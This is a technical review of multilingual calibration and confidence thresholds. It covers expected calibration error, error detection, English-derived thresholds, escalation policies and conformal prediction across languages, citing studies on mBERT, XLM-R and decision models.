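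The proportion of new topics also affects how much a system can gain by discovering them. The frozen French classifier has an accuracy of 0.340. If it does about as well on its four known topics as the English and Spanish classifiers do on theirs, nearly two thirds of the French test texts must be on new topics. French therefore had much more room for improvement than Spanish, where the frozen classifier classified about 64% of the texts correctly.

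The order of the languages is still informative, because if language were the main cause of the differences, one would expect the same languages to do well on both benchmarks. English is well ahead on MILTOOD-C but comes fourth of the 12 languages on MOSLD-Bench. French and Spanish have the same average for the energy score on MILTOOD-C but are 0.25 apart at the first stage of MOSLD-Bench, even though the French and Spanish texts in MOSLD-Bench both came from local news sites. These results don't contradict each other, since the two benchmarks measure different things.

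## Are confidence scores less reliable outside English?

When a classifier built on mBERT or XLM-R is fine-tuned on English examples, its confidence usually matches its accuracy less well in other languages. On a standard sentence-pair task, XLM-R's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3 percentage points in English, 13.3 on average in 14 other languages and 19.1 in Swahili. Fewer studies have tested whether confidence scores also become less useful for identifying the classifier's errors, and their results are mixed. Most studies of both questions train the classifier in English, so they mainly compare a language that has labelled examples with languages that have none.

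### Calibration after fine-tuning in English

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, were the first to study the question systematically. They fine-tuned mBERT and the large version of XLM-R on English examples of four tasks, then measured ECE in each language that had a test set. Two of the tasks, XNLI and PAWS-X, use sentence pairs. In XCOPA, the classifier picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event, and in MARC it predicts the star rating of an Amazon review. For every task except MARC, translators produced the test items from English originals, so the content is the same in every language.

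| Task | Encoder | ECE in English | Mean of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.1 (Swahili) |
| XNLI | mBERT | 5.4 | 12.3 | 45.2 (Thai) |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 14.5 | 20.1 | 29.3 (Swahili) |
| XCOPA | mBERT | 23.4 | 23.5 | 29.0 (Swahili) |
| MARC | XLM-R | 7.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 (Chinese) |
| MARC | mBERT | 9.4 | 11.1 | 17.3 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 (Japanese) |
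| PAWS-X | mBERT | 3.6 | 10.3 | 15.7 (Korean) |

ECE was clearly higher outside English in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was mBERT on XCOPA, where accuracy outside English was 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On XNLI, mBERT's mean ECE outside English was 12.3, but it would be 9.8 without Thai.

The task matters about as much as the language. XLM-R's error on XCOPA in English is more than twice its error on PAWS-X in any language.

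To save computing time, Ahuja and colleagues used only 40,000 of the 392,000 training examples for XNLI. Training on all of them reduced the errors, but they were still much larger for Swahili, Thai and Urdu than for English.

### Which languages have the largest errors?

Ahuja and colleagues compared each language's ECE with three of its properties. The first is the amount of text in that language in the encoder's pre-training data, on a logarithmic scale. The second is syntactic similarity to English, taken from a database of grammatical features. The third is subword overlap, which is the number of word pieces (the units into which the encoder splits text) that the language shares with English, divided by the number that occur in either language. If English and another language each use 30,000 pieces and have 10,000 in common, the overlap is 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.2.

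The table gives the correlations with ECE for XLM-R. A negative value means that languages with more data, or closer to English, tend to have smaller calibration errors.

| Task | Pre-training data | Syntactic similarity | Subword overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | −0.80 | −0.88 | −0.85 |
| XCOPA | −0.85 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
| MARC | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.27 |
| PAWS-X | −0.48 | −0.93 | −0.92 |

These correlations rest on few languages. MARC has six, and a correlation across six points has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For mBERT on XNLI, removing Thai alone changes the correlation with syntactic similarity from −0.38 to −0.88. The three properties also overlap, since languages like Spanish and German have a lot of pre-training text and resemble English, so the correlations alone can't identify the cause.

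### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and a few extra examples

Ahuja and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the errors. The first is temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' method of dividing all logits by one constant, the temperature. With logits of 6, 3 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the top class's probability from 0.95 to 0.77 without changing the predicted class. The developer chooses the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on a held-out set, which can be in English or the target language.

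Label smoothing changes the training targets. Ordinarily, the target probability for the correct class is 1, so training keeps pushing that class's logit further above the rest. Ahuja and colleagues lowered the target to 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 equally among the other classes. With three classes, the classifier matches these targets exactly when the correct class's logit is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, above the other two, and a larger gap increases the training loss.

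The third method is to continue fine-tuning on a small number of labelled examples in the target language, at most 2,500 here. The next table shows how the methods affected XLM-R on XNLI.

| Correction | Needs target-language labels | English | Mean of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.1 |
| Temperature from English | no | 2.0 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Label smoothing | no | 3.2 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
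| Both of these | no | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| Temperature from target language | yes | 2.0 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, with label smoothing | yes | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Further fine-tuning | yes | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| The same, with label smoothing | yes | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

A temperature fitted on English halved the average error in the other languages without any new data. It reduced the English error even more, so the ratio of the other languages' error to the English error rose from 1.8 to 3.3. A single temperature can remove the overconfidence that all languages share, but not the extra overconfidence in some of them. To correct that, Ahuja and colleagues needed labelled examples in each language, though about 500 were enough to fit a temperature on XNLI.

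No method was best everywhere. On XCOPA, a temperature fitted on English data lowered XLM-R's mean calibration error from 20.1 to 16.0, while label smoothing lowered it to 5.5. Further fine-tuning raised accuracy on XNLI from 74.9% to 79.4%. On XCOPA, which had only 100 examples per language, it reduced calibration error but also lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend further fine-tuning with label smoothing when there is enough data, and otherwise temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter.

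mBERT's failure in Thai shows how much the methods can differ. The largest error in any language fell from 45.2 to 37.3 with an English temperature, to 29.8 with a temperature from the target language, and to 4.3 with further fine-tuning. The error of 29.8 is puzzling because a high enough temperature brings every confidence on a three-class task close to 33%. This suggests that the fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best value.

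### Question answering in twelve languages

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found a similar pattern when the encoder has to locate the answer to a question in a passage. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on SQuAD, an English dataset, and tested them on XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. They calculated confidence by applying softmax to the scores of the 20 highest-scoring candidate answers, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

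| | mBERT accuracy (%) | mBERT ECE | XLM-R accuracy (%) | XLM-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.9 | 5.2 | 66.6 | 5.7 |
| Spanish | 55.7 | 9.4 | 54.3 | 12.2 |
| German | 55.0 | 11.1 | 57.2 | 10.0 |
| Arabic | 41.8 | 17.5 | 47.7 | 15.5 |
| Hindi | 39.9 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Thai | 28.2 | 23.2 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| Mean of all 11 other languages | 45.6 | 15.5 | 53.8 | 11.6 |

mBERT and XLM-R both seem to be less confident outside English, but their confidence falls by only about half as much as their accuracy. If a classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, mBERT's mean confidence is about 72% in English and 61% in the other languages, a drop of 11 points, while its accuracy drops by 21 points. XLM-R's mean confidence drops by about 7 points and its accuracy by 13.

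Thai has the largest error of any language with mBERT, but the smallest of any non-English language with XLM-R. This may be partly because about 3% of XLM-R's pre-training text is Thai, compared with 0.3% of mBERT's. A developer can't infer from one encoder's results that a language will be a problem for another encoder.

Calibration also depends heavily on the dataset. mBERT's ECE was much higher on MLQA, a separate question-answering dataset, than on XQuAD, which comes from the same source as the training data. It was 13.0 on MLQA and 5.2 on XQuAD in English, 33.6 and 11.1 in German, and 36.2 and 9.4 in Spanish. Spanish was mBERT's best-calibrated language after English on XQuAD but its worst of seven on MLQA.

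Yang and colleagues also tested whether more training data or more training languages would reduce calibration error. They started with 9,929 English examples and made the training set six times as large, either with other English examples or with translations of the same ones into five languages. mBERT's mean ECE on XQuAD fell from 17.8 to 12.2 with more English and to 5.6 with the translations. The translations also reduced error in languages outside the five, such as Russian and Turkish. In English, however, error rose from 9.9 to 10.9 with the translations and fell to 3.7 with more English examples.

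Versions of BERT made for German, Arabic or Chinese were better calibrated than mBERT. The German version had an ECE of 4.7 on XQuAD, against 12.6 for mBERT, at similar accuracy. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned these models on translated training data, while the mBERT figures closely match those of the classifier fine-tuned in English. The single-language models therefore probably had two advantages, a specialised encoder and training examples in the right language. Good calibration is still possible in German, since 4.7 is slightly below mBERT's ECE in English.

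They conclude that calibration improves with model size, but in their data the large version of XLM-R was worse calibrated on XQuAD than the base version (mean ECE 21.6 versus 12.4).

### Does confidence still pick out the errors?

Neither Ahuja's group nor Yang's measured how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. A system that abstains when confidence is low depends on this separation as well as on calibration. If confidence is too high in one language, a fixed threshold lets more errors through in that language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) examines this problem. The operator can correct it with a stricter threshold if errors still get lower confidence than correct answers, but otherwise no threshold will help much.

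In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested this separation with an mBERT classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex. They trained it on texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, so their main test isn't zero-shot transfer. They compared maximum softmax probability (MSP), which they call softmax response, with Mahalanobis distance and several other scores, including some that use Monte Carlo dropout.

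Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout it stays on, and the classifier processes the same text $T$ times, each time with different units missing. The simplest score averages the probabilities and subtracts the highest average from one:

$$s_{\text{MC}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}$$

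If the top class gets probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85 in three passes, the average is 0.80 and the score is 0.20. Other versions measure how much the probabilities differ between passes, for example by their variance. Khallaf and Sharoff used 20 passes, which took about 21 seconds per test fold, compared with 1.6 seconds for MSP.

Khallaf and Sharoff describe the two approaches differently in their abstract and results section. In the abstract, they write that softmax scores become less reliable in low-resource languages and new domains, while dropout methods perform strongly in all languages and offer more robust calibration. In the results section, they call plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) strong on nearly all measures across the tested languages.

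The results by language support the second description, as long as the test texts come from the same source as the training data. The AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions was 0.70 for MSP and 0.65 for the dropout average in English, 0.64 and 0.62 in French, 0.65 and 0.64 in Russian, and 0.64 and 0.63 in Arabic. All these differences are smaller than the variation between folds. mBERT had training examples in all five languages, including Hindi, and was about equally badly calibrated in each, with an ECE of 15 or 16 points for MSP.

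Two of the scores that measure disagreement had a lower ECE, about 8 points in English. But Khallaf and Sharoff had to rescale these scores before computing ECE, because a variance isn't a probability of being right. The result therefore depends partly on the rescaling.

### A new domain does more damage than a new language

Khallaf and Sharoff then applied the same classifier to other sources: Wikipedia, Vikidia (a children's encyclopedia) and a small set of Spanish news texts with simplified versions. They measured the gain in macro-F1 when the system abstained on the 5% of texts with the highest uncertainty. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes of a score that combines precision and recall. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

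| Test texts | Language in training data | MSP | Dropout average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, English | yes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Same source, French | yes | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Same source, Hindi | yes | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Encyclopedias, English | yes | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Encyclopedias, French | yes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Encyclopedias, Spanish | no | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Encyclopedias, Catalan | no | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| News, Spanish | no | −1.8 | 0.7 |

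Here the abstract's claim about dropout holds up, at least for abstention. MSP lost most of its value on the encyclopedia texts, and the dropout average kept more of it. The losses weren't consistently larger outside English, though. MSP nearly stopped helping in English and French, which were in the training data, and worked better in Spanish, which wasn't. Only Catalan fits the idea that softmax confidence fails in less-resourced languages. The large drop on Spanish news is weak evidence because that set has only 334 sentences and the results varied widely between folds.

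Mahalanobis distance did well on texts from the original source, with an AUROC of 0.72 in English and 0.75 in Russian. On the encyclopedia texts, abstaining based on this score gained only 0.2 points in English and 0.3 in French. One plausible reason is that nearly every text from a new source is far from the training data, whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, provide more recent evidence that the dataset matters. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions, using ten social-media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. On test texts from the training dataset, ECE averaged 12.9 points for one encoder and 13.4 for the other. On other datasets, it averaged 22.6 and 19.5. Temperature scaling fitted on the encoder's own training dataset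 lowered ECE on other datasets to between 10 and 12 points, and fitting it on the target dataset lowered ECE to 5.9.

Piccolo and colleagues didn't publish ECE for each language, but they compared macro-F1 across training sets. For one encoder, training in the same language as the test set raised macro-F1 by about four points on average, though this gain may not hold on new datasets. For the other encoder, it made no difference. The best training set was often from the same corpus as the test set but in another language, such as French Facebook posts for testing on German ones.

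### More training data doesn't always help

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested eight kinds of model in English, Danish and Finnish. Their results are weak evidence about the effect of language because the task, the version of BERT and the kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) text also differed between languages. The English models sorted requests to a voice assistant, the Danish models marked names in news texts, and the Finnish models labelled parts of speech. The best AUROC for recognising OOD texts was 0.92 in English, 0.86 in Danish and 0.67 in Finnish, but any of the differences in setup could explain the gaps.

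Ulmer and colleagues' experiment on training-set size is more informative because it compares models within one language. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 Danish news sentences, then checked on tweets whether the models were more uncertain about words on which they had a higher loss. This relationship was strongest with the least training data. With the largest training set, the rank correlation between uncertainty and loss for one BERT model was 0.56 on news and only 0.25 on tweets. For an LSTM, an older type of network that they trained from scratch, it was 0.50 on news and 0.47 on tweets.

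For the pre-trained models, more data made uncertainty more useful for telling the OOD tweets from news, but less useful for finding the models' errors on those tweets. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gradually makes a pre-trained model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty. The finding needs a larger test, because the Danish OOD set has only 109 texts.

### Calibration and error detection can diverge

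Studies of other kinds of model suggest that calibration and error detection don't always deteriorate together. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each, on the same sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's ECE was no higher in the regional languages, but its confidence scores were worse at ranking errors below correct answers in all three datasets, which monitoring ECE alone would not have revealed.

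The two measures can rank languages differently. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested the language model LLaMA3 on the same multiple-choice questions in several languages. The model's ECE was worse in Arabic (33.1 points) than in Bengali (24.9), but its AUROC for detecting its errors was worse in Bengali (0.58) than in Arabic (0.61).

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used only French questions to train a small linear classifier that predicts, from a language model's internal vectors, whether the model's answer is right. With Qwen3 8B on one set of parallel questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. A version trained on English questions reached about 0.78 in English. For this kind of confidence score at least, English has no inherent advantage when the training examples are in another language.

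Confidence scores can also fail almost completely in a language the classifier wasn't trained on. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a simple classifier without an encoder to sort tweets in 12 African languages by sentiment, then tested it on two new languages, Oromo and Tigrinya. Among the tweets with confidence scores high enough for the classifier to label, it got 34% right in Oromo and 38% in Tigrinya. Random guessing among the three classes would get about 33% right.

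## Does a threshold set in English work in other languages?

A threshold chosen on English data usually lets through more errors in other languages, and often holds back more correct answers too. For 25 recent models, thresholds that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 92.6% on average in 13 other languages and 90.0% in Tamil. A few hundred labelled examples per language are enough to restore accuracy to about 95%, but the system then has to pass many more requests to a person.

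A system may call a tool or file a complaint under a category when the probability of the top option reaches the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, or passes the request to a person or a larger model. A safety filter may block a message when the probability that it is harmful exceeds the threshold.

### Accuracy falls about twice as fast as confidence

The 25 models come from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, a study of decision models by Du, Nguyen and colleagues. Decision models are large language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. Those in the study have 26 to 57 billion parameters, so they are much larger than classifiers built on mBERT or XLM-R. They also work differently inside, but applications use their probabilities in the same way.

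Du and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models in 14 languages on 17 types of task, including intent detection, reading comprehension and recognising harmful requests. The models were among the 27 highest-ranked open-weight models on a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. They compared languages using only parallel items, 1,880 in English and 23,746 matching items in the other languages.

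Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8, so the models became more overconfident. Overconfidence increased in 301 of the 325 combinations of a model and a language. In English, the models were only slightly overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.4 points.

For each model, Du and colleagues then found the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy on the English items and applied it to the other languages. The table shows the results for eight of these languages, averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of answers the system could accept if the threshold were reset to restore 95% accuracy in each language. In English, that share is about 85%.

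| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy at the English threshold | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 61.5% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 66.7% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 70.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72.2% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72.0% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 79.9% |
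| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73.4% |

The English threshold missed its target even in German and Malay, though not by much. Choosing the threshold on half of the items and testing it on the other half gave nearly the same result, with 94.9% accuracy in English and 92.5% in the other languages.

### What happens to 1,000 requests in Tamil?

The Tamil averages translate into the following numbers of requests.

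| Per 1,000 requests | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, English threshold | 862 | 43 | 138 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, own threshold | 600 | 30 | 400 |

With the English threshold, the system escalates more requests to a person in Tamil than in English, but not enough to keep the error rate down. The stricter Tamil threshold escalates another 200 requests. The system would have answered about 50 of these incorrectly and 150 correctly.

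The models became overconfident, and their confidence also became worse at ranking errors below correct answers. The AUROC for this ranking was 0.895 on the English versions of the Tamil items and 0.853 on the Tamil ones. Averaged over all 13 languages, it fell from 0.889 to 0.867. Moving the threshold can compensate for overconfidence, as in the earlier example of two languages with equal AUROC, but the worse ranking still lowers the coverage that a system can reach at 95% accuracy.

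Lower accuracy also reduces coverage, even when the ranking stays the same, because the system has more errors to reject. A rough calculation suggests that the drop in accuracy matters more than the worse ranking. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models answered about 88% of items correctly in English and about 80% in Tamil. The calculation assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread. With the English accuracy and AUROC, the system could accept about 85% of requests at 95% accuracy, close to the actual figure. Lowering only the accuracy to 80% cuts coverage to about 66%. Lowering the AUROC to 0.853 as well cuts it to about 55%, somewhat below the actual 60%.

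### How many labelled examples does a repair need?

Du and colleagues fitted thresholds on 50, 200 or 500 labelled items in each language and tested them on the remaining items. The average accuracy of accepted answers was 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9%, respectively, and in Tamil it was 93.4%, 94.5% and 94.8%. Most of the benefit comes from the first 200 labels, and the lasting drawback is lower coverage.

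Developers can also use the same labels for temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature for each language on 500 items reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) outside English from 4.1 to 2.9 points, while a temperature fitted on English reduced it only to 3.8. The 3.8 average is misleading because the effect of the English temperature depended on the base model. It lowered ECE from 4.0 to 3.0 points for the 13 models built on Gemma 4 but raised it from 4.8 to 13.6 for the two built on Qwen3.5. For those two, even a temperature fitted on the target language left their ECE at 8.9.

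A developer checking ECE might have missed the problem with the threshold. When Du and colleagues pooled all the items in each language, ECE was 5.2 in English and averaged 4.1 in the other languages. When they calculated it separately for each benchmark and then averaged the results, it was 7.2 in English and 9.5 in Tamil. Pooling probably hides part of the error because overconfidence on one task can cancel out underconfidence on another.

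### The base model matters more than the leaderboard rank

Developers make a decision model by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model, called its base model. In an analysis of variance over the 325 combinations, language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy loss and the base model explained 34%. Most of the base model's share came from bases that were weak in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy loss, but 22% of the variation in the growth in overconfidence, compared with 42% for language and 20% for the base model.

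The effect of the base model can be large. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group. Its Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points, and its Gemma 4 model lost 3.0. The Gemma 4 model was only 17th on the leaderboard but had the highest accuracy of all 25 models across the 14 languages.

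The weakness existed before fine-tuning. The untuned Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil, and the untuned Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Du and colleagues then ran 81 fine-tuning experiments of their own. Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil after training on 24,000 English examples, 13.9 when 2,000 of the examples were in Tamil, and 11.9 when 8,000 were. For Gemma 4, replacing English examples with Tamil ones made no clear difference. However, a model fine-tuned from a weak base can lose much less than the base does. The two published models built on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6 points in Tamil, while their untuned base lost 16.3.

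English training data can also improve a model's performance on the same task in Tamil. Adding English mathematics problems to Qwen3.8's training data raised its accuracy on Tamil problems from 56% to 84%. But adding English examples of a retrieval task lowered its accuracy on that task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. Its accuracy in English hardly changed, so a developer who tested only in English would miss the drop.

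### Some tasks lose almost nothing

Outside English, the models' average accuracy fell by 9.8 points on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 8.3 on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 5.5 on intent detection, and 0.1 on topic classification. Confidence on XNLI fell by only 4.0 points, so overconfidence grew by 5.9. On reasoning tasks, confidence and accuracy fell by the same amount.

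When Du and colleagues analysed the benchmarks separately, the choice of benchmark explained 24% of the variation in accuracy loss and language explained 13%. Particular combinations of benchmark and language explained another 35%. In Swahili toxicity detection, for example, accuracy on human-translated items fell by 37 points. Language explained 60% only when they averaged the results over tasks. A threshold that transfers well for classifying text by topic could therefore fail for a safety filter in the same language.

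### Translations by language models understate the loss

The benchmark's results also depend on how the items were translated. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items written or translated by people, but by only 0.6 points on the 21% of items that Du and colleagues translated with a large language model.

These items cover different tasks and languages, so Du and colleagues also tested human and language-model translations of the same questions. The models did better on the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, average accuracy was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with the language model's and 98.8% in English. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with the language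 model's.

Du and colleagues think the language model's translations may be easier for the models because they stay closer to the English text. Errors in the human translations could also contribute, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. But if real Tamil messages are more like the human translations, a developer who translates an English test set with a language model will probably choose too low a threshold.

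### One threshold can also hold back correct answers

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found that the main drawback of a shared threshold can be lost coverage. They sent the same 1,000 MASSIVE requests in 51 languages to three commercial decision models and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. When one request asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognised the intent in all three of the paper's example languages, but its probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. The threshold therefore rejected the correct answers in Swahili and Javanese.

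The table gives coverage, then the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For the last column, another language model first translated the Swahili requests into English.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% / 5.1% | 36% / 5.8% | 58% / 7.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% / 3.6% | 41% / 5.2% | 72% / 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% / 3.6% | 48% / 4.0% | 76% / 6.1% |

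Coverage was lower in every other language than in English for all three models. Lower accuracy explains only part of this, because even among requests that a model got right in both languages, it accepted the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. For gpt-6-luna, ECE did not differ detectably between English and any other language.

The threshold didn't keep errors low on every task. On XNLI, gpt-6-luna's error rate among accepted answers was 11% in English and 29% in Urdu, and its coverage fell from 68% to 47%. The open-weight models also had their largest loss on XNLI.

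Yao and colleagues also used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, together with human translations into English. When both answers were correct, the models still accepted the English version more often, by 25 to 33 points, so translation from English doesn't fully explain the results.

With a separate threshold for each language, chosen to give a 5% error rate, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average of the other languages. The error rate on new requests also exceeded 5% about half the time, since random variation can put the true error rate on either side of the target. To be 90% confident that the error rate is at most 5%, a developer needs a stricter test. With 500 labels per language, such a test found an acceptable threshold in 87% of trials for Microsoft's model, 78% for Perplexity's and only 18% for gpt-6-luna. For the open-weight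 models, about 200 labels were enough to meet the weaker requirement that accuracy be close to 95% on average.

Translating requests into English nearly eliminated the gap in accepted answers at the 0.9 threshold, but the benefit depends on the translator and the language. When Fadli and colleagues machine-translated regional languages into Indonesian, Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 cases, though it rose by 11.7 points in Buginese, Jev's weakest language.

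Another classifier was based on XLM-R, and its developer had fine-tuned it on MASSIVE data in all the languages. The rate at which it accepted correct answers differed by only 1.8 points across languages, and its coverage in English was 91%. However, up to 13.9% of its accepted answers were wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial models. The smaller difference between languages seems to be partly because its confidence scores are high almost everywhere.

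### Who gets the larger model?

Some systems answer each request with a small model and escalate uncertain requests to a larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of models. Each pair had a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one from the same family with 3 to 4 billion. Their confidence score was the probability of the top option minus that of the second. They ranked requests in all four languages together and escalated the half with the lowest scores.

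The system escalated English requests least often. The largest difference was with the Qwen3 models on Belebele, where it escalated 28% of English requests and 59% of Hindi ones. The table averages results over the three pairs of models and three benchmarks. The last column shows accuracy when the system escalates half the requests in each language.

| Language | Escalated | Accuracy, shared ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
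|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that the shared ranking most clearly hurts English, because its accuracy is 1.4 points lower than with equal shares. But English answers are still the most accurate by a wide margin. Sending more requests in other languages to the larger model can also make sense, because on Belebele, switching from the small to the large Qwen3 model raised accuracy by 30 points in Bangla and 16 in English. The policy hardly affected total accuracy, with no detectable difference in seven of the nine combinations of models and benchmarks.

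Confidence helped choose which requests to escalate on only two of the benchmarks. AUROC here measures how well the small model's low confidence identifies errors that the large model would correct. It averaged 0.71 for topic classification, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.51 for difficult exam questions. On the exam questions, the small models got at least 63% of answers wrong even among the fifth they were most confident about. When confidence is this uninformative, the shared ranking can send more requests from some languages to the large model without selecting the ones that need it.

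The second model doesn't have to be larger. Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of emotion decisions on which Jev was least confident to IndoBERT, an Indonesian encoder they had fine-tuned on the regional languages. The combination reached a macro-F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone, because the two models made different errors.

### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

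Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The version that Vangala and Navya used starts with $n$ labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. Each example gets a score of one minus the probability of its correct label. The developer chooses a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

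$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.70, the classifier returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30. For a text with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it returns one label and the system acts on it. For 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, it returns two labels and the system escalates the text.

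The returned set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time if the labelled examples and the new texts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random samples from the same source meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, but the sets will be larger.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all texts. Vangala and Navya applied one threshold to news in 16 African languages, and the prediction sets contained the correct label 90.2% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. With a separate threshold for each language, the figure was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. The system then escalated 42.9% of Somali articles, up from 9.5%, and the accuracy of its automatic Somali labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%.

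Even when the guarantee holds, it limits wrong automatic labels to 10% of all texts, including those the system escalates. It doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers. The near-random Oromo labels described earlier stay within the limit because the classifier labelled only 9.3% of Oromo tweets with the shared threshold, so its errors made up about 6% of all Oromo tweets.

About 100 to 200 labeled texts per language were enough for fairly steady results. With 20, the sets contained the correct label about 90% of the time on average, but this rate had a standard deviation of 6 points between random samples, compared with 2 points with 200. The labeled texts also have to resemble those the system will receive. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on the official development data for African tweets and tested them on the official test data, the rate fell to 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic.

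A guarantee for each language can widen the gap between languages in how often requests get a single label. When Yao and colleagues applied this method to gpt-6-luna with one shared threshold, English requests got a single label 30 percentage points more often than requests in the language with the lowest rate. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 51 points. Part of the increase came from OpenAI rounding the probabilities to two decimals, and with another conformal score the gap grew only to 35 points.

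In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the prediction sets also met their target in both languages but were larger in Arabic. With a Qwen model and a 90% target, the sets contained an average of 63% of the answer options in English and 78% in Arabic. The questions differed between the two languages, so language may not be the cause. Within each language, the share of sets containing the correct answer varied by medical subject and was as low as 81% for microbiology in English and 78% for surgery in Arabic.

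## Why does a classifier's confidence depend on the language?

The best-supported cause is the choice of languages in the labelled training data. In one experiment, training detectors of machine-written text on English, Spanish and Russian instead of English alone raised their average F1 in eight unseen languages from 0.71 to 0.88, with about the same number of training texts. Unequal pre-training data and poor word splitting probably matter too, but the main experiments on them measured accuracy or F1, not confidence. Errors in translated test sets can also make a classifier look overconfident when it isn't.

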